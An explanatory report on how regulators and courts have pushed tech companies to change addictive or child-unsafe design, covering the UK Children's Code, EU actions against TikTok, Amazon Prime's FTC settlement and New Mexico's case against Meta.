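In August 2024, Google hired Character.AI's founders and many of its researchers in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, most of which went to investors and employees. Character.AI also had to pay for lawyers and for the computing power behind millions of free conversations, and it competed with larger companies whose chatbots could play characters too. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits. The ban on open-ended chat may have contributed to the bankruptcy,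 but the lawsuits that led to the ban would have been expensive even without it.

The bankruptcy created a new risk for users because the company could sell their conversations. Forty-two attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, roughly 3% of the company's former valuation. A court must still approve the sale. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will continue and that users' data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

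## Rules that bind a whole industry: Britain, the European Union and Amazon's settlement

When Character.AI stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters, its competitors were not required to do the same and could gain the users it lost. A law can limit this competition, which Harris called an arms race in 2013, by applying to every company at once. Britain adopted design standards for children's data in 2020, and the European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since 2024. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used an older law on online subscriptions to make Amazon simplify how people refuse or cancel Prime, its paid membership.

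### What the Children's Code requires

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, wrote the Children's Code. It covers apps, games, websites and connected toys that under-18s are likely to use, even if the company made them for adults. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) lists 15 standards. Privacy settings must be high by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default, taking account of the child's best interests. Location tracking and optional profiling (using personal data to predict what someone will like or do) must be off by default. Companies must not nudge children into weakening these protections.

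Suppose a 14-year-old opens an account on a photo app. Under the Code, strangers shouldn't see her posts or her location unless she changes the settings. If she tries to change them, the app should explain what will happen and suggest that she ask an adult if she has any concerns.

The Code took effect on 2 September 2020, and companies had a year to comply. The ICO and the courts must take it into account when they judge whether a company has broken data protection law, although the Code itself is not a new law. The maximum fine for breaking data protection law is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

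The Code is based on data protection law, so it covers engagement features only where they use personal data. The ICO warns that using children's data to make an app hard to leave is likely to be unlawful, and recommends pause buttons and an active choice instead of personalised autoplay. The Code would probably not cover a game that uses the same techniques on every player to keep them playing, without using their data.

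### Counting the changes

In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Wood (2024) tried to find out whether such rules change products. He searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for announcements about children's privacy and safety, and recorded the date and type of each change. He also wrote to 50 companies, but only eight replied, and none gave much detail.

Wood found 128 changes between 2017 and early 2024. Meta announced 61 of them, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. The busiest year was 2021, with 42. Changes to defaults show the clearest pattern, with 12 in the four years before 2021 and 25 in 2021 alone. The companies announced 21 of those 25 in the summer or early autumn, around the September deadline. These included Instagram's private accounts for new users under 16.

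The timing suggests that the Code caused the changes, but companies also faced other pressure in 2021. American state attorneys general were pressing Facebook to abandon a version of Instagram for children under 13, and Congress was paying more attention to teenagers' safety. Wood had no comparison group of similar companies outside the Code's reach. The companies also changed many of their defaults in countries other than Britain, which could mean that the Code had effects worldwide or that something else caused the changes.

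The announcements are little help in judging the Code's effect. Only five mentioned any law, and none mentioned the Code. Wood points out that companies have little incentive to credit regulation, since this might encourage more of it. Counting announcements is also a poor measure, because adding an information page counts as much as making every teenager's account private.

Wood concludes that regulation was driving significant changes. He is probably right about the 2021 defaults, because they match the Code's standards as well as its deadline. Meta's internal documents add some support. The employee who complained that private accounts were "about looking good to regulators" didn't name the ICO, but clearly thought regulation was a motive.

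However, Wood is a former deputy commissioner of the ICO, so he was not a neutral observer. The Digital Futures for Children centre, which published his study, is a joint project of the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation. The foundation's chair, Baroness Kidron, led the parliamentary debate on the Code. *UK Age Appropriate Design Code Assessment* (Mootz and Blocker, 2024) attributes 91 changes on six platforms to the Code. Wood used that review to fill gaps in his own list, so it doesn't independently confirm his total.

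### What happened after the first wave

Wood's follow-up covers 70 platforms and 108 changes between 2024 and 2026. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) reports that the most common type of change at the four largest companies had shifted from defaults to tools that someone has to turn on, such as parental controls. This is discouraging because so few parents and teenagers used Instagram's optional tools.

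This doesn't mean that the companies removed their earlier defaults, because the study counts new changes, and a company can make accounts private by default only once. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that the large companies had already built their defaults and were now putting their effort into features that are easy to announce and hard to verify. She also criticises Britain's Online Safety Act, a separate law from 2023, for treating a company that follows the regulator's codes as having met its legal duty. The company then has no legal reason to do more, even if children are still at risk.

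Seven in ten British children aged 11 to 17 encounter harmful content, the same proportion as before the Online Safety Act's duties towards children began in July 2025, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Ofcom intervention pushes Snap, Meta and Roblox to commit to child safety*. This is stronger evidence about the Act than about the older Code, which deals with data and not directly with content.

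The ICO has imposed few large fines over children's data. In 2023 it fined TikTok £12.7 million for failing to keep out children under 13 and mishandling their data, and TikTok dropped its appeal only in September 2026 (The News International, *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine*, 2026). In February 2026 it fined Reddit £14.47 million. Reddit had banned under-13s but did nothing to check ages until July 2025 (ICO, *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures*, 2026). Reddit withdrew its appeal in December (Wraight, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*, 2026).

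Both fines are below the £17.5 million that even a small company could face in theory, and both concern children who should not have been on the service. Neither case tested whether personalised autoplay or an endless feed breaks the Code, so companies still don't know how strictly the ICO would enforce it against these features.

### Cookie banners before and after enforcement

Cookie consent banners show more clearly what enforcement adds, because European websites had a legal duty for years before most of them complied. Sites must ask permission before setting cookies they don't need to function. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required that permission to be a free and active choice.

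In 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues published an audit of 680 popular British websites that used consent banners from one of the five leading suppliers. They checked for three minimum conditions: visitors had to take some action to consent, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and optional boxes had to start unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three.

The researchers also tested banner designs on 40 people. Removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. If half of visitors consent when the accept and refuse buttons are both visible, nearly three quarters would consent when refusing takes an extra step. The experiment was small, but it helps explain why so few sites offered the refusal button.

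France's data protection authority, the CNIL, dealt with the problem one fault at a time. In December 2020 it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million for setting advertising cookies without properly asking for consent. Google then began asking, but visitors to Google and YouTube could accept with one click and needed several to refuse. In January 2022 the CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook over this imbalance. It gave them three months to fix it in France, after which each would owe €100,000 for every day of delay.

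In April 2022, Google announced a banner with "Reject all" and "Accept all" buttons of equal size. It launched the banner on YouTube in France, then extended it to Search and to the rest of Europe. Google said it was following directions from the CNIL. The evidence that the regulator caused the change is much stronger here than for the Children's Code, because the CNIL demanded a particular change, and Google made it close to the deadline, starting in the CNIL's own country.

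The fine alone was too small to explain this. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $258 billion in 2021, so €150 million was roughly six hours of revenue. More fines could have followed in other countries, and Google could not easily defend a banner that broke such a simple rule. An order to make two buttons equally prominent is also easy to check, unlike an order to protect children's best interests.

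The button counts as kept. But although Google fixed its cookie banner, it left a similar imbalance in its account creation process. In September 2025 the CNIL fined the company €325 million, partly because people creating a Google account had found it easier to accept cookies for personalised ads than cookies for generic ones.

### The Digital Services Act and TikTok Lite

The Digital Services Act goes further than the rules on cookies and children's data. Online platforms may not show minors ads based on profiling, and those open to minors must give them a high level of privacy and safety. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their design poses to users' mental well-being, repeating the assessment every year. They must offer at least one feed that doesn't depend on profiling. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide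 annual turnover.

The Act's ban on deceptive interfaces excludes practices that consumer law or the GDPR already covers, so other rules govern most cookie banners and subscription traps.

The Commission had an early success against TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app that launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Adults could earn points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. TikTok launched the programme without first doing the risk assessment the Act requires. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them two days later. In August the company made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch a similar one.

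Unlike the companies in most cases so far, TikTok gave up a feature that increased engagement, not one that protected users. It also gave up little, since the rewards were new, available in two countries and unnecessary to the main app. The Commission opened its other case against TikTok, which concerns the main app, in February 2024. By November 2026 it had still not made a final decision on the app's addictive design.

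### Infinite scroll and rabbit holes

In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings in its case on the design of the main TikTok app. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides.

| 2026 | Preliminary finding against TikTok |
|---|---|
| February | Infinite scroll and other features are addictive by design |
| July | TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults |
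| November | The "For You" feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos |

The February finding concerns how a constant supply of new videos can put people into what the Commission calls "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission also considered TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss, which is consistent with the company's own test of its 60-minute prompt. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

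In November the Commission turned to TikTok's ranking formula. If a teenager lingers on a video about sadness or dieting, the feed shows her more of the same. The Commission considers TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective. According to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), it wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to what people say they want and make the controls easier to reach. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

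Experiments at Twitter and Facebook that ranked posts by what people say they want give the Commission's remedy some support. But nobody has published a test of a TikTok-style feed ranked without using viewing time. People watch many videos without pressing anything, so stated preferences would give the company much less information for ranking videos than viewing time does.

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, and a fine of 6% of that would be about $11 billion. Chan gives the maximum fine as 6% of TikTok's own revenue, which would be much less. Even the larger fine would be a single payment, whereas a less absorbing feed could cost TikTok money every year.

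The Commission opened a similar case on Facebook and Instagram in May 2024, over compulsive use, rabbit holes and weak age checks. It does not seem to have announced a final decision. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials describe the November findings as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The part of the Meta case about recommendations therefore can't have reached the same stage by then.

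### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

A decision against TikTok would bind only TikTok, although its competitors would surely read it. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) wants binding rules for the whole industry instead of quick fixes by one company. The Commission proposed some rules of this kind in the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026.

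The proposal contains nearly twenty new obligations and would apply directly in every member state, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would blacklist certain dark patterns and require an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Digital Fairness Act*). Fines for cross-border abuses could reach 6% of global turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026). None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions and could change any of it.

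The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, or about €30 for each person in the EU. The estimate includes the value of lost time, so it depends on how much an hour of scrolling is worth and how many hours the rules would save.

If addictive features stay on until someone turns them off, the off switch is the weakest part of the proposal, because few people will use it, as Instagram found with hidden like counts. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, similarly complains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal leaves too much work to users. An off switch respects adults who enjoy an endless feed, but so would keeping these features off by default and letting adults turn them on.

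The UK government has announced default protections for 16- and 17-year-olds that will deal with infinite scroll and overnight use of social media. Their effect will depend on how easily teenagers can turn them off, as the effect of TikTok's passcode did.

### Amazon Prime and the limits of subscription revenue

All these rules deal mainly with companies that sell advertising. Amazon also has a large advertising business, but it charges for Prime, which cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year in the United States in 2025. If advertising were the only reason companies resist ethical designs, Amazon should have made Prime easy to refuse and cancel.

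The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over how it enrolled shoppers in Prime and how it let them cancel. According to the agency, a shopper at the checkout saw a large button offering free delivery, which also enrolled her in Prime, and a much less noticeable link for refusing. To cancel, it said, she had to find the right page and then get through four pages, six clicks and 15 options. She saw reminders of her benefits and offers of other plans before she reached the option that ended her membership. Amazon employees called this process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

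Citing internal documents, Business Insider reported in 2022 that Amazon employees had warned since at least 2017 that people were joining Prime by accident. Amazon tested clearer sign-up pages, but managers shelved them when fewer people joined. The FTC's complaint quotes employees who called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer", and alleges that executives slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier because they would hurt the company's results. Business Insider also reported that cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017, after Iliad began.

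These A/B tests had the same flaw as the ones that counted against the pause screen. A clearer page reduces sign-ups partly because fewer people join Prime by accident, but a test that measures success by the number of new members counts that reduction as a loss.

A company can even profit from subscribers who don't use its service. Suppose a woman joins Prime by mistake while buying batteries and notices ten months later. She has paid $149.90, and Amazon has delivered one small parcel. A member who orders every week pays the same amount over that time, but Amazon has to deliver more than 40 parcels. An advertising company earns nothing from someone who never opens its app. Amazon benefits when members shop more, so it doesn't want everybody to forget about Prime, but it had little financial reason to remind the members who had forgotten.

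Amazon made changes when regulators pressed it. After complaints from consumer groups, it agreed with the European Commission in July 2022 to let Europeans cancel Prime in two clicks. It kept the old process for Americans until April 2023, about two years into the FTC's investigation and two months before the FTC sued. Amazon had already built a simpler process for Europe, so technical difficulty can't explain the delay.

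A judge ruled in September 2025 that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled days later, shortly after the trial began. It admitted no wrongdoing and had maintained that Prime was clear and simple to join and leave. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, offer a clear button for refusing Prime, and make cancelling as easy as joining. Automatic refunds of up to $51 went to people who had joined through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in a year.

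The $2.5 billion total equaled nearly three weeks of Amazon's subscription revenue, which was about $44 billion in 2024. The penalty was large by the FTC's standards, but Amazon may have earned much of it back over the years from people who joined by accident, though nobody outside the company can calculate how much.

The settlement binds only Amazon. The law behind it, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, requires every online seller to disclose the terms clearly and offer a simple way to stop recurring charges, but sellers can dispute what counts as "simple". In 2024 the FTC adopted a more precise rule that would have required all sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. An appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs.

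Subscriptions reduce the pressure to keep people scrolling, but they create a different conflict when people join and when they try to leave. Amazon dropped or delayed clearer sign-up and easier cancellation until regulators intervened, much as Instagram did with private accounts.

### Objections to the rules

Companies complain about the cost. Most respondents to the ICO's consultation on the Children's Code supported its aims, but online services and their trade associations had significant concerns, according to the ICO's *Age Appropriate Design Code of Practice* (2020). Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and age checks over hundreds of millions of users, while a small one may decide that serving a country isn't worth the expense. The image-sharing site Imgur blocked British users in September 2025, less than three weeks after the ICO warned its owner, MediaLab, of a fine (Lewis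 Silkin's *The ICO steps up on protecting children online* (2026)). The eventual fine was only £247,590. The ICO rightly called the withdrawal a commercial decision, but British adults lost access to Imgur too.

The privacy objection is harder to answer, because a company that must treat children differently has to work out who is a child. Age checks can involve scanning someone's face or passport, and the ICO acknowledges a tension between checking ages and limiting data collection. The checks are also unreliable. Posos Devrani cites a survey in which around a third of British children said they had got past one, and more than a quarter of parents had let their child do so.

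Companies can avoid this under the Children's Code by applying its protections to everyone. Adults who want a public account or personalised recommendations can then switch them on. Few large companies do this, probably because most adults would leave the settings alone and advertisers pay more to reach adults than teenagers. Age checks let a company protect children without giving up the data of its most profitable users, so some of the loss of privacy comes from the business model and not only from the rules.

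A rule's effect on free expression depends more on what it restricts. Wood warns that limits on recommendations could keep teenagers from useful information about mental health, and that strict age checks could exclude children who have no identity documents. In the United States, the objection also has a constitutional basis. California passed its own version of the Children's Code in 2022, and NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued. A federal judge blocked the law in 2023. The following year, an appeals court upheld the block on a requirement that companies report and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content, because it would probably make them censor lawful speech. The court sent most of the rest back for further review. A default that hides a child's location is easier to defend against this objection, because it doesn't require a company to judge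 what anyone has written.

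## A court orders design changes: New Mexico v. Meta

In August 2026, New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid had to work around the same free-speech objection when he ordered Meta to change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18. He told the company to hide like counts, silence many notifications and limit teenagers' time on the apps. He also found autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations harmful, but did not order Meta to change them.

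### Two trials in one case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, and the court split the case into two phases. In the first, a jury decided whether Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading young people about the risks of its apps. In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

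The jury's figure of 75,000 refers to people, not misleading statements. According to the judgment of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, the jury had to estimate how many New Mexicans under 18 used the apps because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. About 195,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram in March 2024, so 75,000 is roughly 38% of that month's teenage users. The jury's figure can only be a rough guess, since nobody knows how many teenagers would have given up Instagram after reading a warning.

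In the second phase, Biedscheid considered without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the whole community. New Mexico's courts had applied the idea to a sewage plant that contaminated groundwater and a horse corral that brought flies and filth to a residential area. Meta objected that its apps are private services, but Biedscheid answered that their harm spreads into schools, hospitals and police work.

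Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory. A court can order a factory to stop polluting and clean up the damage, they argued, but not to close or make something else. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating the apps as the factory, the posts and ads as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. A commentary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likens the order to the clean-up of a toxic waste site.

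The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, with $420 million for treating young people and most of the rest for screening and education. The state had asked for $3.7 billion in May (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*) and $953 million in June (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta*). The judge cut the spending period from 15 years to five and reduced the total again because other companies share the blame. Including the jury's penalty, Meta owes $942 million, or about 32 hours of its revenue.

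### The dispute over causation

Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. New Mexico's expert Zachary Ward used a 2023 survey of the state's students, along with published research, to estimate that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He estimated that these children make up one in ten of the whole age group. The two figures imply that nearly half of the state's children that age have such a concern, so his definition must be broad.

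An invented example shows how such an estimate works and how it can go wrong. Suppose 500 of 1,000 teenagers use social media heavily, and 150 of them have symptoms of depression, compared with 100 of the 500 light users. If heavy use causes the whole difference, it accounts for 50 of the 250 cases, or 20%. But if half the difference exists because unhappy teenagers scroll more, heavy use accounts for only 25 cases, or 10%. Ward adjusted for other influences the survey recorded, but a survey taken at one time can't easily show whether the scrolling or the unhappiness came first.

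Biedscheid found Ward's analysis reasonable and said three of Meta's experts took too restrictive an approach. He also noted that none of the three regularly treats patients, which has little bearing on a question about statistics. His better argument was that a civil court doesn't need scientific certainty. Under New Mexico law, Meta's conduct could count as a cause even if poverty, family trouble and other apps contributed too. The psychologist Jean Twenge cited experiments in which people who gave up or reduced social media became less lonely and less depressed, which is better evidence of cause than a survey.

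Still, most of these estimates concern social media in general. In a 2024 survey of American teenagers, 73% used YouTube daily, 57% TikTok, 50% Instagram and 20% Facebook. To connect the harm to Meta, Biedscheid relied partly on New Mexico educators, who said Instagram caused more trouble in their schools than other apps. The finding that Meta contributed to the harm is defensible, but Ward's percentages are too uncertain to show how much.

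### What Meta must change

The order's main design rules for users under 18 are listed below.

| Feature | Rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Like counts | Hidden by default | A parent can allow a change |
| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days | Messages from connected users and urgent alerts |
| Time | No more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined | None stated |
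| Instagram accounts | Private by default | A parent can allow a change |
| Contact with adults | No messages from unconnected adults, and no recommending teenagers' accounts to them | None stated |
| Meta's AI chatbots | No romantic or sexual conversations | None stated |

The rule on like counts is stricter than anything Instagram planned for Project Daisy, because a teenager can't turn the counts back on alone. The notification rule resembles the default Quiet Mode that Instagram's leaders had refused, but it has a large exception for messages, so a 14-year-old in a busy group chat could still have her phone buzz at 2 a.m.

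The limit of 90 hours a month works out to about three hours a day, but a teenager can use the hours unevenly, for example by spending six hours a day on the apps for 15 days. The limit mainly affects extreme users. The heaviest 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on Facebook, or 145 hours in a 30-day month, and would have to cut their use by at least 38%. Someone who spends two and a half hours a day would never reach the limit.

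Many of the measures came from Meta. On addictive use, Biedscheid wrote that he was "in large measure, adopting Meta's proposals", and he found the company's plan for notifications compelling. He also took most of the rules on checking ages from Meta's list. Accounts were already private by default under Teen Accounts. But according to KVIA, the state had asked for hidden like counts and the 90-hour limit.

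The order makes even the protections Meta already had harder to remove. For five years, Meta can't end or weaken the protections in the order without the state's written agreement or the court's permission. In 2025, Facebook turned its demotion of political posts into a setting that users have to find. Under this order, Meta couldn't do the same to hidden like counts in New Mexico without that approval, even if A/B test results were bad.

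The five-year period began on 6 August 2026, but it pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, a financial guarantee that it will pay if it loses. The order doesn't specify whether Meta must follow the design rules during the pause.

Meta must file a public report on its compliance every 30 June and 31 December. The state also wanted an independent monitor, but Biedscheid thought its description of the monitor's job was vague and refused to appoint one. The reports can show that Meta has hidden like counts without showing whether teenagers sleep more or feel better. The order does set a target for results on child sexual abuse images. Meta must improve its rate of detecting new ones by at least 5% by the end of the term.

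### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Two American laws limited what the judge thought he could order. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a website is not the publisher or speaker of what other people post there. If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on Facebook, she can sue him but generally not Meta. The First Amendment to the Constitution prevents the government, including its courts, from restricting free speech. It protects a newspaper editor's choice of which stories go on the front page, and Meta argues that its feeds are expressive too.

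New Mexico tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over Meta's own designs and statements instead of users' posts, as the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains. Biedscheid agreed that Section 230 did not block such a claim. He relied partly on a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed, in which a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap from the consequences of designing a feature that encouraged dangerous behaviour.

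He was much more cautious about the remedy. In paragraphs 160 to 173, he sorted Meta's features by how closely they are connected to content. He thought he could change notifications and like counts without touching the posts themselves, because a notification can arrive when the app is closed and a like count is a number that Meta adds to somebody else's post. Autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations determine how users see other people's posts, so an order against these features might violate the First Amendment or Section 230.

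The judge accepted that these features cause harm. He found that Meta's design makes it "irresistibly compelling to start scrolling" for many people, and that recommendations can trap them in "rabbit holes". The factory comparison helps explain why he still left the feed alone. A factory can often filter its smoke and go on making the same product. Notifications are somewhat like the smoke, but a feed that chooses posts to keep people watching is both Meta's product and, on the judge's own findings, a source of the harm.

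His distinction is less convincing for infinite scroll. Meta could put a "Show more" button after every 30 posts, and the same posts would still appear in the same order. The 90-hour limit cuts a teenager off from every post once she reaches it, which seems a greater restriction on speech than making her tap a button. If the limit is lawful, the button seems lawful too. Meta could use the same comparison on appeal to argue that the time limit should be struck down as well.

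Courts also disagree about whether a platform's recommendations are its own expression. In a TikTok case that Biedscheid cited, an appeals court treated the app's recommendations as TikTok's own expression and therefore held that Section 230 did not cover them. That reasoning makes it easier to sue over recommendations, but it also strengthens a company's claim that the First Amendment protects them. A federal court in California has since found that Meta was unlikely to prove that its feeds are expressive, and refused to suspend a state law on addictive social media, according to MLex's *Meta seeks stay of Calif. social-media addiction law pending appeal* (2026). Meta appealed. If it loses, other judges may feel freer to order changes to feeds.

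### Only one company in court

The judge's other reason was that Meta was the only defendant, so he had no power over TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, which also use autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations. He feared that changing these features at only one company would unreasonably damage its business. When discussing age checks, he also predicted that strict rules for Meta alone would drive users to other apps.

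This is the arms race that Harris described in 2013, cited here as a reason for a court to hold back. Some teenagers would surely switch, but Biedscheid didn't estimate how many. The same objection applies to his time limit, since a teenager who reaches it on Instagram can open TikTok. He probably accepted the limit because it affects few users, while a less absorbing feed would affect everyone under 18.

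Another reason he rejected the state's proposals on ranking was that he found them "vague and aspirational". The expert Arvind Narayanan had testified that Meta could ask users more often what they value, judge changes over longer periods and give more weight to safety. These are sensible ideas, and Facebook's own experiments support some of them. But a court can check whether a phone received a notification at midnight much more easily than whether a formula gives enough weight to well-being. France's privacy regulator could also check compliance more easily when it demanded that refusing cookies be as simple as accepting them.

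For the features he left alone, Biedscheid ordered Meta to educate teenagers. Meta must show them a banner linking to safety information at least once a week, and must show new teenage users an information screen every day for their first 30 days. Some of these screens will explain how to reset the recommendations. This is a weak remedy for a feed he considers very hard to stop scrolling. TikTok's break videos gave similar advice, and most users skipped them within seconds.

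### Objections from both sides

Meta argued that the state's requests were impossible to meet and unlawful. New Mexico wanted the company to verify with 99% accuracy that children on its apps were at least 13. Meta replied that it might have to withdraw from the state, according to Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*. The threat was a bargaining tactic, but the technical complaint was reasonable. Few 13-year-olds have identity documents, and a federal privacy law restricts collecting data from younger children, including data that could train software to recognise them.

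The judge imposed no such threshold. He called reliable age checks the key to protecting teenagers, but he adopted Meta's plan for improving them, which he conceded was "far from ideal or sufficient". This weakens the whole order, because hidden like counts and private accounts can't protect a 14-year-old whom Instagram has classified as an adult.

Other critics thought the order did too little. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) notes that the order covers only children in New Mexico, sets no deadline for introducing the features and leaves open whether they will work. Torrez praised the ruling but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do for children online, according to KANW (2026). His department now wants New Mexico's legislature to require age verification. Unlike Biedscheid's order, a statute could apply to every platform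 in the state, though the platforms would probably challenge it in court.

### The Los Angeles verdict and the states' settlement

The day after the New Mexico verdict in March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a lawsuit by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, most of it payable by Meta. Meta appealed that verdict too, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports.

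The verdict required no design changes. A personal injury award compensates one person, and the companies could pay it and leave their apps as they were. The verdict matters because other claims are pending. A thousand awards of the same size would cost $6 billion, although each plaintiff would have to prove her own injury.

Meta's settlement with the other states in August went further than Biedscheid's order in some respects. According to Meta, it lets teenagers turn off autoplay and choose a feed without personalised recommendations. A company can agree to features that a judge may not be able to impose. Both features are opt-in unless a parent requires them, so few teenagers will probably use them.

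The settlement is also meant to address competition. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major platforms accept comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Michigan Public reports that federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours.

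On the day of the announcement, a New Mexico senator asked the state's lawyer Steven Perfrement whether New Mexico would have been better off joining the other states. Perfrement replied that Meta would almost certainly give New Mexico's teenagers the settlement's features too, because it is hard to run a separate version of the app for one small area, according to Searchlight New Mexico. He may be right, but Meta has promised those features only to the participating states. The settlement's default limit of two hours a day, which a parent can lift, is about 60 hours a month, well below New Mexico's 90. But New Mexico did get a ban on romantic chatbots, which its justice department says the settlement lacks.

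### Appeals and further trials

Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico judgment, and in August it asked to post a $1.8 billion bond to stop the state from collecting the money during the appeal. Torrez told Good Morning America that he expected the appeals to take months or years. No appeals court seems to have ruled on the order by early December 2026, and there is no public evidence of how far Meta has complied.

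In a separate New Mexico case, a judge ordered Meta on 21 October to pay a much larger penalty, $25 billion, for misleading the public about its handling of personal data, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Experts quoted in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026) say Meta has a strong chance of getting that amount reduced on appeal.

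Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts also continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Some will end before reaching a jury, as one closely watched addiction case against Meta did when the plaintiff dropped the remaining claim, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Ordered to Pay $567M and Overhaul Teen Safety on Facebook, Instagram*. In October, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, still warned investors about further trials involving young users, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Meta's first compliance report to the New Mexico court is due on 31 December, unless an appeal has suspended the deadline.

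## What restraint costs a company, and which incentives change the sum

Biedscheid, the New Mexico judge, left Meta's feeds alone partly because its competitors would not have had to change theirs. Companies face the same problem when they decide whether to protect users voluntarily. A company that cares only about profit will adopt a protective design if

long-run gains + expected penalties avoided > lost revenue + users lost to rivals

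with every term converted into money over the same period. Long-run gains come mostly from people who stay because the product treats them better. An expected penalty is the size of a fine or settlement multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

Managers have other motives too, but a design that fails this condition will last only as long as someone senior is willing to pay for it.

Suppose a video company is considering a late-night pause screen for every teenager. The screen would cost $70 million a year in lost advertising revenue, and teenagers who left for a rival app would cost another $30 million. Users who stayed longer would eventually bring in $50 million. Without the screen, the company faces a 5% chance each year of a $600 million penalty, or $30 million on average. Counting the avoided penalty, the benefits come to $80 million and the costs to $100 million, so the company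 decides against the screen. If the chance of a penalty doubled to 10%, the benefits would rise to $110 million and the company would adopt it.

An A/B test can measure the $70 million cost within weeks, but the other numbers depend on judges, competitors and what users do years later. A manager who counts only measured effects therefore sees the cost and no benefit.

### Why two companies may both refuse

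Suppose two similar companies, A and B, face the same choice. If both adopt the pause screen, neither loses teenagers to the other, so each gains $80 million and loses $70 million. If only one adopts it, the other gains the $30 million. The table shows each company's annual result in millions of dollars, compared with today.

| | B adopts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | A +10, B +10 | A −20, B +30 |
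| A refuses | A +30, B −20 | A 0, B 0 |

Company A makes $20 million more by refusing the screen, whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore refuse, although each would be $10 million better off if both adopted it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that requires the screen everywhere solves it, and both companies should welcome one.
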